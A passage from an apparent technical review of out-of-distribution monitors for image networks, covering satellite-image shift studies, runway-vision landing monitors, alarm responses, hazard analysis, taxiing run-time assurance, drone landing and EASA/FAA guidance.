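Ekim and colleagues set *T* to 10% and use about three clusters for every ten images, so the average cluster has three or four images. One familiar image is therefore nearly always enough to make its cluster familiar. In effect, a wild image counts as unfamiliar if no familiar image is among its closest neighbours.

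Most of the monitors described so far learn only from familiar images. TARDIS also learns from unlabeled images of the new places. Its results therefore show whether a classifier trained on both can tell old places from new ones, which is easier than detecting a new place without having trained on images of it. To use TARDIS in a landing system, engineers would have to collect or render images of each destination beforehand.

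### Changes of place, time and content

Ekim and colleagues tested the detector on two datasets. EuroSAT has 27,000 Sentinel-2 satellite images of Europe, each labeled with one of ten land uses, such as forest or highway. They split it at its middle longitude, trained on the western half and tested on the eastern half. They also trained on nine of the ten land uses and tested on the tenth. The other dataset, xBD, has much sharper images of places before and after disasters, and the network's task is to mark the buildings. They trained on one disaster and tested on another, or on the same place at another time.

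The last column of the table, FPR95, is the share of one group that the detector misclassifies when its threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly.

| What changes | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Western Europe | Eastern Europe | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Place (nearby), same kind of disaster | Santa Rosa wildfire | Woolsey fire | 0.93 | 0.27 |
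| Place (distant), same kind of disaster | Nepal floods | US Midwest floods | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Place (nearby) and kind of disaster | Hurricane Matthew | Mexico earthquake | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Place (distant) and kind of disaster | Hurricane Matthew | Nepal floods | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Time | Portugal before a wildfire | The same area afterwards | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Content | Nine land uses | The tenth | 0.56 to 1.00 | 0.88 to 0.00 |

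The comparison between Western and Eastern Europe is the cleanest test of a change of place in the table, because the satellites and land uses stay the same. The detector did worse on it than on any change of disaster or date. The near-perfect result for the two floods is less informative, because images of two disasters can differ in date, season, light and viewing angle, and a classifier could separate them from those differences alone.

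The choice of layer had a large effect. When Ekim and colleagues gave the classifier the true labels and tried ten layers on the European split, FPR95 ranged from 0.09 at layer 48 of 217 to 0.77 at the last convolutional layer. On the held-out land uses, FPR95 at that last layer never exceeded 0.28. This is probably because training for land use pushes the network to discard, by its final layers, the features that distinguish a French field from a Polish one, while keeping those that distinguish a field from a lake. A monitor on the last layer of a runway detector, such as the box check of Dario and colleagues, may therefore be bad at detecting a new airport. Ekim and colleagues picked the best layer for each experiment, which requires labelled images of the new place.

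The TARDIS paper also compares its method with five established detectors and reports that TARDIS has the best average AUROC, 0.98 on covariate shift and 0.95 on held-out land uses. But the individual TARDIS results in the paper's table average only about 0.95 and 0.88. The best rival scored 0.95 and 0.93, so TARDIS is probably about as good as existing detectors on covariate shift and somewhat worse on held-out land uses. The two sets of TARDIS figures may come from different runs.

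In their last experiment, they attached the detector to a network that traces the boundaries of farm fields and gave it 1,200 random images of land around the world. It mostly flagged deserts and polar regions, which makes sense because the network was trained on images of farmland. For 21 countries with known field boundaries, they compared the skewness of the detector's scores (how lopsided their distribution is) with the network's accuracy. Accuracy tended to be poor where skewness was low, but skewness explained only 16% of the variation in accuracy. With 21 countries, chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about once in 14 tries.

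### A detector that notices floods but not another continent

Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, separated place from time and content more cleanly. Their images show parts of Germany and Louisiana before and after floods. They tested whether detectors could tell pre-flood images from post-flood ones, images without visible flooding from images with it, and one region from the other using only pre-flood images.

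Their detector, ODEED, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. It turns an image into noise by a fixed calculation, turns the noise back into an image and compares the result with the original, either pixel by pixel or with a measure closer to human perception. They tested it against an autoencoder and the nearest-neighbour distance inside a network that labels roads and buildings. Each table cell gives the AUROC for Germany, then Louisiana.

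| Detector | Time (before or after flood) | Content (flood visible or not) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODEED, perceptual difference | 0.88, 0.95 | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.54, 0.68 |
| ODEED, pixel difference | 0.66, 0.69 | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.41, 0.61 |
| Autoencoder, pixel difference | 0.28, 0.26 | 0.58, 0.69 | 0.85, 0.28 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.52, 0.76 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.94, 0.81 |

The detectors that were best at finding floods did little better than chance at detecting a new place, and sometimes worse. Nearest-neighbour detectors did well on new places but badly on many of the other changes. Le Bellier and Audebert suspect that the diffusion model generalises well enough to rebuild images of another region, while the labelling network learns features specific to its own region. The results fit the driving experiments of Keser and colleagues, where nearest neighbours in a labelling network did poorly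 on fog, rain and obstacles. An engineer who chose a monitor for its results in bad weather could easily end up with one that does not detect a new airport.

Another problem with the autoencoder is that its score for place mostly reflected that images of one region are harder to rebuild, whichever region it had trained on. Its AUROCs in the two directions were 0.85 and 0.28, which add up to 1.13. A score that ignored the training data and measured only how detailed an image is would give AUROCs that add up to 1, because if it ranked images of one region above images of the other 85% of the time, it would do the opposite 15% of the time. The nearest-neighbour AUROCs add up to 1.75, which no fixed property of the images could produce. Swapping the familiar and unfamiliar places is an easy check that a runway experiment could copy.

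Le Bellier and Audebert also used the diffusion model trained on one region to detect floods in the other. It separated images from before and after the Louisiana flood as well as the local model did (0.95), but all the scores shifted, so the threshold would have to change too. Similarly, a fog monitor could separate foggy images from clear ones equally well at a new airport, yet raise far too many or far too few alarms with a threshold set elsewhere.

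### Accuracy lost and changes noticed

Neither study reports how much accuracy the original network lost in the new region. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) measures both the accuracy loss and how well detectors catch the shift. Almansour and Tonguz trained land-use classifiers on one collection of aerial images and tested them on another, using only the categories the two share. The accuracy of their smallest network fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, so it made nearly nine times as many errors. Six detectors that judge one image at a time mostly failed to detect the change, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 and FPR95 between 0.83 and 0.88.

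Statistical tests on windows of 16 to 64 images did better, and one flagged most shifted windows even at 16. Windows help because averaging reduces the spread of the scores. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 means unfamiliar images score about 0.95 standard deviations higher on average. Averaging 16 independent images makes the spread four times smaller, so the same gap equals 3.8 standard deviations of the averaged scores and the AUROC exceeds 0.99.

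On an approach, however, all 16 images show the same airport. If half of the variance in the scores comes from differences between airports, averaging cannot remove that half, and the AUROC reaches only about 0.82. Windows that mix many places therefore overstate what a landing system would gain.

Other researchers measured only the drop in performance. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) tested eight models pretrained on satellite images on 11 tasks with five kinds of shift, including new places, dates and sensors. The models did about 20% worse on shifted data, whatever their size or design. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026), the overall accuracy of a model trained on American fields fell from 0.646 to 0.402 across four sets of reference maps, ordered from nearest to farthest from the United States. Two measures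 that give rare crops more weight also fell, but not steadily with distance.

Distance on the map is a poor guide to how well a classifier will work in a new place. In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier in each of many countries, tested it in the others and compared it with one trained locally. They measured the loss relative to the local classifier's accuracy, so an imported classifier that gets 60% right where the local one gets 80% has a loss of 25%. They then tried to predict this loss from the distance between the two countries' images. They calculated that distance by matching the images of one country to those of the other so that the total difference between matched images was as small as possible.

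For satellite images from 25 countries, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the loss (1 would mean that it ordered the pairs of countries perfectly). It used only embeddings that a pretrained network computes from latitude and longitude, not the images. Distance in kilometres was the weakest predictor. These results support the hint in Lindén and colleagues' study that resemblance to the training airport matters. Engineers could use such a measure to choose training airports, although it predicts the average loss in a country, not the error on one approach.

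Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, tested which signals reveal that a network is wrong. They used a small decision tree to accept or reject each image based on three signals: how unfamiliar the location and terrain are, how far the image's embedding is from those of the training images, and how much an ensemble disagrees. In mapping burnt land, the network failed on 33% of the test images. When the tree kept only the half it rated safest, the failure rate fell to 9%, compared with 14% when disagreement alone was used to choose the half. For floods and landslides, the combination did no better than disagreement alone when half the images were kept.

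The tree used disagreement in all 30 runs on every task. It also used the density of training images near the location in every run on floods, where the images came from around the world. This somewhat supports Daedalean's ensemble, since the aim here was to catch errors. Xia and Bouganis had found disagreement weak at recognising unfamiliar images, which is a different aim.

How often a detector flags images as unfamiliar may not predict how accurately a classifier labels them. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a classifier of radar images remained accurate on a dataset that the detector mostly flagged as unfamiliar, but was less accurate on one with fewer flags.

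### Why a new place rarely comes alone

Most of these tests changed more than the place. Zhang and colleagues list terrain, season, imaging conditions and instruments among the causes of geographic shift. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that their two collections differ in several ways at once, and *RSPDBench* (2026) criticizes broad benchmarks, including EarthShift, for the same problem. The crop study uses a different reference map for each region, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from the maps.

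A monitor can seem to recognise new airports when it is only detecting a change in the weather. For example, engineers might test a monitor with images of 20 airports in summer and 20 new airports in hazy autumn weather. If the monitor measured only contrast, it would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it would raise no alarm at a new airport on a clear day and would reject a familiar one in haze.

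Splitting the images at random makes this worse, because images of one place often share a date, a camera and the same sunlight. If some are used for training and others for testing, the detector can score well by recognising the day they were taken.

Runway datasets have the same problem. Tools like Google Earth Studio lay satellite pictures over the terrain, and each picture has its own season, haze and shadows. When researchers switch to another airport, these change too, and no setting in the tool can change the airport alone. Flight simulators avoid this because they can show two airports in the same weather and lighting.

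In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) simulated cloud and sensor faults on unchanged satellite scenes, so that only the conditions varied. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 0.15, yet a check on the networks' confidence accepted nearly every image. Ensembles did not fix this. A test of whether a system detects new places needs a similar control, with weather and sensor held fixed while the place changes.

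### What carries over to an approach camera

The findings about method should carry over to airports because they concern how networks represent images. The layer that best detects a new place may work poorly for other purposes, a score that detects new weather may miss a new place, and the right threshold can vary by place. Visual similarity is also likely to matter more than geographic distance, since a coastal runway in Portugal may look more like one in California than one in the Alps.

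The detection rates should not carry over to approach images. Every pixel of a satellite image shows the place, and each EuroSAT pixel is 10 metres across on the ground. An approach image also contains sky, and its scale changes during the descent. EuroSAT's images also have 13 spectral bands. Several are infrared and respond to vegetation and moisture that an ordinary colour camera may not register.

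The link between place and error is probably also weaker for runways. A land-use or crop network has to interpret the whole landscape, which varies widely between regions. A runway network may rely mainly on the runway and its standard markings, as Daedalean's seemed to. A 20% loss in a new region is therefore a poor estimate of the loss at a new airport, and a detector that reacts to the landscape could raise many alarms at airports where the runway network works well.

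### A test with four cells

A runway monitor needs to be tested on familiar and unfamiliar airports, each in nominal and changed conditions. Both groups must have the same changed conditions, such as haze at dusk, and the same simulator, camera and range of distances. The images of familiar airports must come from approaches not used in training. Otherwise the monitor may only be recognising images it has already seen.

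Engineers should assign whole airports, never single images, to one of three groups. They train on the first group, choose the layer and the threshold on the second, and use the third only for the final test. In Ekim and colleagues' experiment, results ranged from 0.09 to 0.77 depending on the layer, so testing on the same group used to choose the layer could inflate the results substantially.

None of the runway studies described so far covered all four combinations of airport and condition. Dario and colleagues ran their monitors only on new airports. Lindén and colleagues covered familiar airports in both conditions and new airports in nominal ones, but they measured the detector's performance and had no monitor.

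The numbers in the following table are invented. It shows each of three monitors' average novelty score over 20 airports per group, scaled so that scores for familiar airports in nominal conditions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last row gives the share of images on which the estimated position is unacceptably wrong.

| Invented results | Familiar airports, nominal | Familiar airports, changed | New airports, nominal | New airports, changed |
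|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Monitor B | 0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Monitor C | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong positions | 2% | 12% | 9% | 30% |

In nominal conditions, A's score rises by only 0.2 at new airports (third column). With 20 airports in each group, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two averages by about 0.3, so A is a weather monitor. B responds almost entirely to place. C's score rises by 1.0 for either change alone and by 3.5 for both together, which is 1.5 more than the sum of the separate rises, so it reacts strongly to the combination. Comparing only the first and last columns would wrongly suggest that all three monitors recognise new airports and that B is the weakest.

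C may be a better choice to install than B. With a threshold of 1.64, which about 5% of familiar airports exceed in nominal conditions, B would reject around 60% of new airports in good weather, although the network gets 91% of the images there right. C would reject about a quarter of those airports, and 97% of new airports in changed conditions, where the error rate is highest. C cannot distinguish a new place from bad weather, but its scores rise roughly with the error rate.

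These averages could still hide a few airports where the network nearly always fails, as could those of Dario and colleagues. The experimenters should therefore publish each airport's score and error rate.

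## What the aircraft does after an alarm: taxiing, landing and regulators' requirements

A monitor's alarm helps only if the aircraft can do something better than follow the rejected output. Monitor C in the invented test would reject about a quarter of new airports in good weather. Whether those rejections are a nuisance or a danger depends on what the pilot or autopilot can use instead and how much time is left.

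### Responses in order of the time left

A small aircraft approaching at 70 knots, a plausible speed, covers 36 metres a second. Daedalean's system starts to guide it 2 nautical miles from the start of the runway, about 103 seconds before it gets there, and stops at 0.3 nautical miles, with 15 seconds left.

| Response | When it is possible | What the aircraft needs | What the airport needs |
|---|---|---|---|
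| Refuse to engage | Before the approach | Another way to land, or fuel to go elsewhere | Nothing, if the pilot can land by eye |
| Drop single frames and coast | At any point, for a second or two | A filter with a good model of the aircraft's motion | Nothing |
| Change to radio or satellite guidance | Early enough to settle on the new path | A suitable receiver and autopilot | Radio antennas, or a ground station that corrects satellite signals |
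| Alert the pilot | While the pilot can still correct the path | A pilot who is ready to take over | A runway the pilot can see |
| Go around | Until shortly before touchdown | Engine power, and a pilot or another system to guide the climb | A clear path for climbing away |

The least disruptive response is for the system not to engage. In the system that Balduzzi and colleagues describe, guidance starts only after the software matches the selected runway with an entry in its onboard database. If the manufacturer scored airports in advance from rendered approaches, it could store the scores in that database, and the crew would learn before take-off if they could not use the system at their destination.

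Coasting means the Kalman filter predicts the aircraft's position without a new measurement. In the 2021 system, the filter receives no data from inertial sensors or the pilot's controls, so its prediction depends on a speed and direction estimated from earlier images. If the estimated sideways speed is wrong by half a metre per second, the predicted position is off by one metre after two seconds and by five metres after ten, which is a third of the way from the centre line to the edge of a runway 30 metres wide.

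Using a filter to extrapolate from earlier frames is a reasonable way to get through a moment of glare, but a poor response to an unfamiliar airport. There, the frames before the alarm are as doubtful as the rejected ones, and the filter would carry their error forward. Balduzzi and colleagues list an extrapolated position among the possible causes of wrong guidance.

After an alarm, the aircraft can switch to other guidance only if the airport has the equipment for it. According to I-Connect007's *'Eyes' for the Autopilot*, a trade-press article on an automatic landing by the Technical University of Munich, the instrument landing system (ILS) uses antennas on the ground, and satellite-guided automatic landing also needs a ground-based system. Smaller airports lack this equipment. They are also the most likely to be missing from training data collected at busy airports, so the aircraft tends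 to lack this fallback where an alarm is most likely.

One aim of the FAA project was to find out whether a camera could serve as a backup when GPS fails or someone transmits false signals. An aircraft using the camera for that reason cannot go back to GPS after an alarm.

A pilot can take over easily in the conditions for which Daedalean designed its system. The minimum visibility slightly exceeds the distance at which guidance begins, so the pilot should see the runway throughout. A system approved for fog would not have this fallback, since the pilot might see no more than the camera does.

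Going around needs engine power, and Balduzzi and colleagues exclude unpowered approaches from the system's intended uses. It may also not help at an unfamiliar airport, because the camera will record the same runway and surroundings on the second approach and the monitor will probably raise the same alarm. The crew need another way to land there or enough fuel to reach another airport.

### Lost guidance and wrong guidance

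How readily a monitor should raise an alarm depends on how the consequences of a false alarm compare with those of a miss. Balduzzi and colleagues include a functional hazard analysis, which lists the ways a system can fail and grades each by its worst plausible effect as Minor, Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic. They analyse a system that advises a pilot and one that lands an aircraft without a pilot, although they include the pilotless case only as an example.

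| Failure | Advising a pilot | Landing without a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, with an alert | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, without an alert | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, with an alert | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong, without an alert | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring raises spurious alarms | Minor | Minor |

With a pilot on board, losing the guidance adds only a little work, because the pilot notices and lands by eye. Wrong guidance is worse because it can look right for a while, and the safety margin has shrunk by the time the pilot sees the error. Without a pilot, if guidance is lost without an alert, the autopilot holds its attitude or altitude until a higher-level system detects the loss. If the guidance is wrong and nothing detects it, the autopilot can fly the aircraft into the ground.

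These severity grades support making the monitor sensitive, because a correct alarm turns a Catastrophic failure into a Minor one and a false alarm is only Minor. Dario and colleagues similarly treated a needless rejection purely as lost availability.

But the Minor grades in the pilotless case depend on the aircraft having another way to land. A pilotless aircraft may have none at a small airport without radio guidance, and a false alarm then means diverting or landing with no guidance at all. Balduzzi and colleagues also simplify by not distinguishing between phases of flight, so an alarm 100 seconds from the runway gets the same grade as one with 15 seconds left. The case for a sensitive monitor is strong early in the approach and weakens as the aircraft has fewer alternatives.

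If 10% of approaches are to new airports, the network gives persistently wrong guidance on 1% of those, and the monitor misses one in ten of the approaches with wrong guidance, then wrong guidance goes undetected on one approach in 10,000. Aviation safety rules customarily require catastrophic failures of airliners to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. To reduce undetected wrong guidance to one in a billion approaches, the monitor could miss only one in a million of the approaches with wrong guidance. No experiment on runway images has shown a miss rate close to that.

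Balduzzi and colleagues therefore say the pilotless system would need an independent function that cross-checks the guidance against data from other sensors. Daedalean's novelty score does not meet that condition because it comes from the same networks and camera as the guidance.

They also assign each function a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check it. Level A is the strictest. Guidance and monitoring are both at level C in the advisory system and both at level A in the pilotless system. A monitor that contains a neural network would therefore have to meet the same standard as the network it monitors, and would be difficult to verify for the same reasons.

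For wrong guidance without an alert, Balduzzi and colleagues draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to the failure. The causes it names include locking onto the wrong runway, locking onto something that is not a runway, a wrong runway width in the database, and a mistaken choice by the crew. The tree has no separate entry for a network that finds the correct runway but misjudges its shape, which is the failure an unfamiliar airport would cause. That failure would have to come under a general entry for incorrect quantities.

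### How often the alarm would sound

At 70 knots, an aircraft covers the last 1.4 nautical miles to the start of the runway in 72 seconds, and a camera that takes six images a second produces 432 frames in that time. If a monitor checks every frame and rejects 1% of those from familiar airports, independently of one another, the chance that it rejects none during an approach is 0.99⁴³², or about 1.3%. Roughly 99% of approaches to familiar airports would therefore include at least one false alarm, and the average approach would have more than four.

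Ending the guidance at 0.3 nautical miles, as Daedalean does, leaves 339 frames and lowers the figure only to 97%. To limit false alarms to one approach in 100, the monitor could reject at most one familiar frame in about 43,000. Bruvik and colleagues set the geometric check to one in 100,000, which would be strict enough but lets larger errors through.

The usual remedy is a persistence rule, under which the aircraft responds only after several rejected frames in a row. Daedalean's runway tracker already works this way, locking onto a runway after a set number of consecutive detections and dropping it after a set number of consecutive misses. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that if the detector misses the runway in 10% of frames, a tracker with a limit of five misses has a 1.6% chance of losing the runway within five minutes. With a limit of ten, the chance is about one in six million.

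The improvement is so large because the calculation multiplies the 10% by itself five or ten times, which is correct only if the frames are independent. Balduzzi and colleagues say they assume independence for simplicity and would include correlations in a complete assessment. But they also found that the runway extractor's errors stay correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames, averaged over the training approaches, so an aircraft that is hard to locate in one frame is usually still hard to locate in the next.

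The table shows how this affects a rule that requires five rejected frames in a row. In every row, the monitor rejects 1% of familiar frames overall. In the middle row, rejections come in bursts that last three seconds on average, and the chance that a burst ends is the same at every frame. The three-second average is an assumption based loosely on Daedalean's measurement of the extractor's errors, not of a novelty score.

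| How the false alarms fall | Approaches with at least one rejected frame | Approaches with five rejected in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 99% | About 1 in 24 million |
| In bursts averaging three seconds | 22% | 18% |
| On every frame of one approach in 100 | 1% | 1% |

The rule removes practically all false alarms when they occur independently from frame to frame, but when they come in bursts it prevents them in fewer than a fifth of the affected approaches, because most bursts last longer than five frames. To limit false alarms from bursts to one approach in 1,000, the rule would have to wait for 97 frames, or 16 seconds, during which the aircraft would fly nearly 600 metres on guidance that the monitor has rejected.

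The last row is closest to the case where novelty is a property of the airport. The monitor might always flag the same familiar airport, perhaps because it is the only one in the training set with snow around it. Waiting does not help in that case, because the cause remains.

Requiring several rejected frames in a row also affects how often a monitor detects unfamiliar airports. Suppose that a monitor rejects 30% of the frames from such airports at random. Nearly every approach will contain a rejected frame, and about half will contain five in a row. A monitor with the same per-frame rate that rejects every frame at three airports in ten, and none at the other seven, will detect 30% of the airports whether the alarm requires one rejected frame or five in a row.

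In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) of the French company Thales argue that a single wrong output should not endanger a well-designed system, because its engineers will have made sure that no single fault can. A model that keeps failing is more dangerous, because another part of the system may fail in the meantime. They propose checks on three timescales. The first tests the present output, the second detects patterns such as oscillation in the recent past, and the third extends the current trend to predict whether the output will soon leave its permitted range.

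Only the check on the present has been tested so far, on pictures of car-part welds. It caught at least 90% of the seriously blurred, dark or overexposed images, but about a fifth to a third of its alarms were false. The proposal is still a useful guide for landing. Glare or a dirty frame is a short-timescale problem, and the right response is to coast, whereas an unfamiliar airport is a long-timescale problem, and the right response is to stop using the system.

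The monitor could assess the airport once, at the start. Between 2 and 1.4 nautical miles, the camera takes about 185 frames in about 31 seconds. The monitor could combine its scores over that stretch to determine whether to continue while every response in the first table is still possible. The runway is small in those frames, so a later check on the crop would still be necessary.

### Taxiing: slow down or stop

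Researchers have tested complete responses to an alarm mainly on the ground, where an aircraft can brake. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace. A neural network uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of the runway or taxiway, and the software steers by that estimate. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, which collects the results of a US defence research programme, the team built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform.

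Three monitors estimate the same distance without the network. One adds up velocities from satellite navigation, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors. The painted line gives a fresh position that can correct the satellite estimate. The inertial estimate drifts, but it keeps working if the other two monitors fail. A selector continually chooses the monitor with the smallest estimated error.

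A contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow or halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, which grows with the square of speed. An aircraft rolling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 10²/2 = 50 metres to stop. If it is heading 3 degrees away from the centre line, it drifts 2.6 metres sideways while stopping. At 5 metres per second, it needs 12.5 metres and drifts less than 0.7. Slowing also gives the network time to recover and the monitors time to produce a more certain result, which avoids needless stops on a runway.

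The fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. Cofer uses it to let the aircraft recover from a temporary slow or halt command. The aircraft's distance from the centre line triggers the alarm, and familiar images are evidence that the network can be trusted again. At an unfamiliar airport, this arrangement would let the network steer as long as it kept the aircraft near the centre line. Once the monitors had intervened, the unfamiliar images would presumably keep the aircraft slow or stationary.

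To test the design with badly trained networks, the team deliberately trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In the examples, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs, false alarms or misses. Because the change was in lighting, the demonstration is evidence about covariate shift. However, the satellite and inertial monitors do not depend on what the place looks like, so they should work as well at a new airport as at a familiar one.

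The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the code follows them. These proofs establish that the software switches when it should given the monitors' estimates, but not that the estimates are right. Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for taxiing, but for landing he lists the decision to land or go around only as a further problem to work on.

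*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022), from NASA and Boeing, proposes a similar design for a network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line in the X-Plane simulator. A monitor checks the system once or ten times a second, and a switch replaces the network's output when an important check fails. The fallbacks range from dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position and the motion since, to stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

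The checks use temporal logic, a notation for conditions that unfold over time. One check is meant to raise an alarm if the aircraft points more than 10 degrees off the centre line and does not return to within 8 degrees in about 10 seconds. The gap between the two angles keeps the alarm from repeatedly switching on and off when the error hovers around a single limit.

The printed formula is stricter than that, because it requires the error to stay above 10 degrees until it falls to 8 or less. A reading of 9 degrees therefore violates it immediately. The intended rule would be that whenever the error exceeds 10 degrees, it must reach 8 degrees or less within the time limit. Persistence rules are easy to get slightly wrong, so engineers should test them separately from the networks.

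He and colleagues also used simulation to choose the limit on the distance from the centre line. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and counted the runs that stayed within each limit. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet. About half succeeded with 40 feet, and starts to the left of the line went much better than starts to the right. All the runs appear to have succeeded with 50 feet, the largest limit shown.

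A limit chosen this way is specific to one runway. On a runway 75 feet wide, the edge is only 37.5 feet from the centre line, so a limit of 40 feet would let the aircraft leave the pavement before any alarm. The monitor's settings therefore need to change with the airport, even if its design stays the same.

### Drones: choose another place to land

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, but a drone can sometimes land somewhere else. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) describes a drone that must land after a failure about 50 metres above a city, without hitting roads, cars or buildings. A network labels every pixel of a camera image, and the software ranks the areas that seem free of these hazards. A monitor then checks the best candidate. If the monitor rejects it, the software moves to the next, and if none passes, the drone switches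 off its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

The simplest monitor reruns the same network on a small full-resolution patch around the candidate. The first pass used a reduced image to save time, so the second has more detail. The researchers added two variants. One treats a pixel as unsafe when the network scores a safe label and an unsafe one almost equally. The other runs the network repeatedly with some of its units randomly switched off and measures how much its outputs vary.

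The researchers measure success by how much a given part of the system lowers the hazard score of the chosen landing place. A place that contains any unsafe area scores 1, and all others score at most 0.5. Choosing a place with the network lowered the average score by 0.50 compared with the parachute alone. The table shows what two monitors added on ordinary images, and what the simplest added when the researchers blurred or fogged the images.

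| Images | Monitor | Unsafe places rejected | Safe places rejected | Further fall in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second look | 82% | 11% | 0.144 |
| Ordinary | Second look, hesitation counts as unsafe | 90% | 19% | 0.122 |
| Fog | Second look | 66% | 20% | 0.099 |
| Motion blur | Second look | 94% | 51% | 0.026 |

The more cautious monitor caught more of the dangerous places than the simpler one but made the drone less safe, because it also rejected more good places, which more often left the drone with a worse candidate or with the parachute. Under motion blur, the second look caught nearly all the unsafe places but rejected half of the safe ones and lost most of its benefit. This is direct evidence that a monitor's value depends on what happens after a rejection, which its false-alarm and miss rates don't measure.

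The results fall far short of the reliability a crewed aircraft would need. On ordinary images, the published rates imply that about 36% of the candidates were unsafe, as were about 10% of those the monitor accepted. Delays also matter in an emergency. The second look added about two seconds per image, and the version with repeated runs added over 30 seconds for almost no gain.

Guerin and colleagues took the 70 test images from different video sequences than the training images, to test the system at other locations. This is one of the few experiments in which a monitor triggered a response at places missing from the training data. But they had no comparable test on familiar places, so the effect of the new locations is unknown. All the images also come from one dataset, with the same camera angle and a similar height.

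A landing aeroplane also has far fewer places to land. It is usually heading for one runway, and if the monitor rejects that runway, the aircraft goes straight to its last resort. The drone results suggest that engineers should judge a landing monitor by simulating whole approaches, including the go-around, diversion and second attempt. An alarm that sends an aircraft with little fuel away from a usable runway can do more harm than the error it was meant to prevent.

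### What the regulators have asked for

Aviation authorities normally approve software by checking that it does what its written requirements say and nothing else. Engineers cannot check a neural network this way because they cannot trace its weights to requirements. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), the conference paper on the Collins demonstration, starts from the premise that current methods cannot verify and certify such components. Runtime monitoring is attractive because it shifts part of the verification from the network to a simpler system around it.

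EASA set out its approach in a roadmap in February 2020 and published a 143-page concept paper in April 2021. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, the concept paper contains a first set of technical objectives for Level 1 applications, in which the software assists a person. Companies could use it to prepare for approval until there were formal rules and accepted ways to comply with them. EASA used Daedalean's landing system as one of its worked examples and placed it in Level 1. An aircraft that lands itself would fall under Levels 2 to 3.

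The concept paper grew partly out of joint projects in which EASA and Daedalean worked out a development process for learned systems. The process requires engineers to define the space of inputs on which the network should work, show that their data cover it, and design an OOD monitor to check whether a new input belongs to it. Any statistical guarantee on the network's errors assumes that inputs in flight come from the same distribution as the test data, and the safety argument relies on the monitor to check that assumption.

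EASA distinguishes between complete data, which cover every part of the operating space, and representative data, which also match how often each situation occurs. To illustrate one way to measure completeness, Balduzzi and colleagues divided the ranges of three position parameters into ten intervals each, giving 1,000 cells, and found images in about 700 of them. These cells don't account for a runway's surroundings, so a dataset could fill all 1,000 with approaches to a single airport. Surroundings are harder to divide into intervals than distances or angles, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that covering them may need more advanced techniques.

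Their list of inputs for testing the monitor has a similar gap. It contains images from outside the operational design domain (ODD), images with defects, and crops without a runway. An unfamiliar airport inside the ODD fits none of these categories, so a company could test its monitor on the whole list without learning how it handles new airports.

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann have extended their analysis tools to help developers meet EASA's objectives, which they describe as numerous. For a landing system, the most useful objective to add would be a minimum number of held-out airports.

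The FAA set no comparable objectives in the 2021 project. It commissioned the research partly to inform its later policy on neural networks, and the document states that it is not FAA policy. The project considered approving such systems first as optional safety equipment for small aircraft, where the pilot remains responsible for the landing. This option is consistent with the grades in the hazard analysis.

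An industry standard, ASTM F3269, addresses part of the gap between the two agencies. Both taxiing projects draw on it. It describes how to keep an aircraft within safe limits when one of its functions is too complex to verify, by monitoring that function and switching to a safe alternative. Cofer describes the aim, still unmet in 2020, as a standard good enough for the FAA to accept, so that a company could update the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. The standard concerns unmanned aircraft, and its approach requires a safe alternative.

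Both agencies have published more guidance on AI since 2021, so these documents show where their requirements started, not what a manufacturer must satisfy today.
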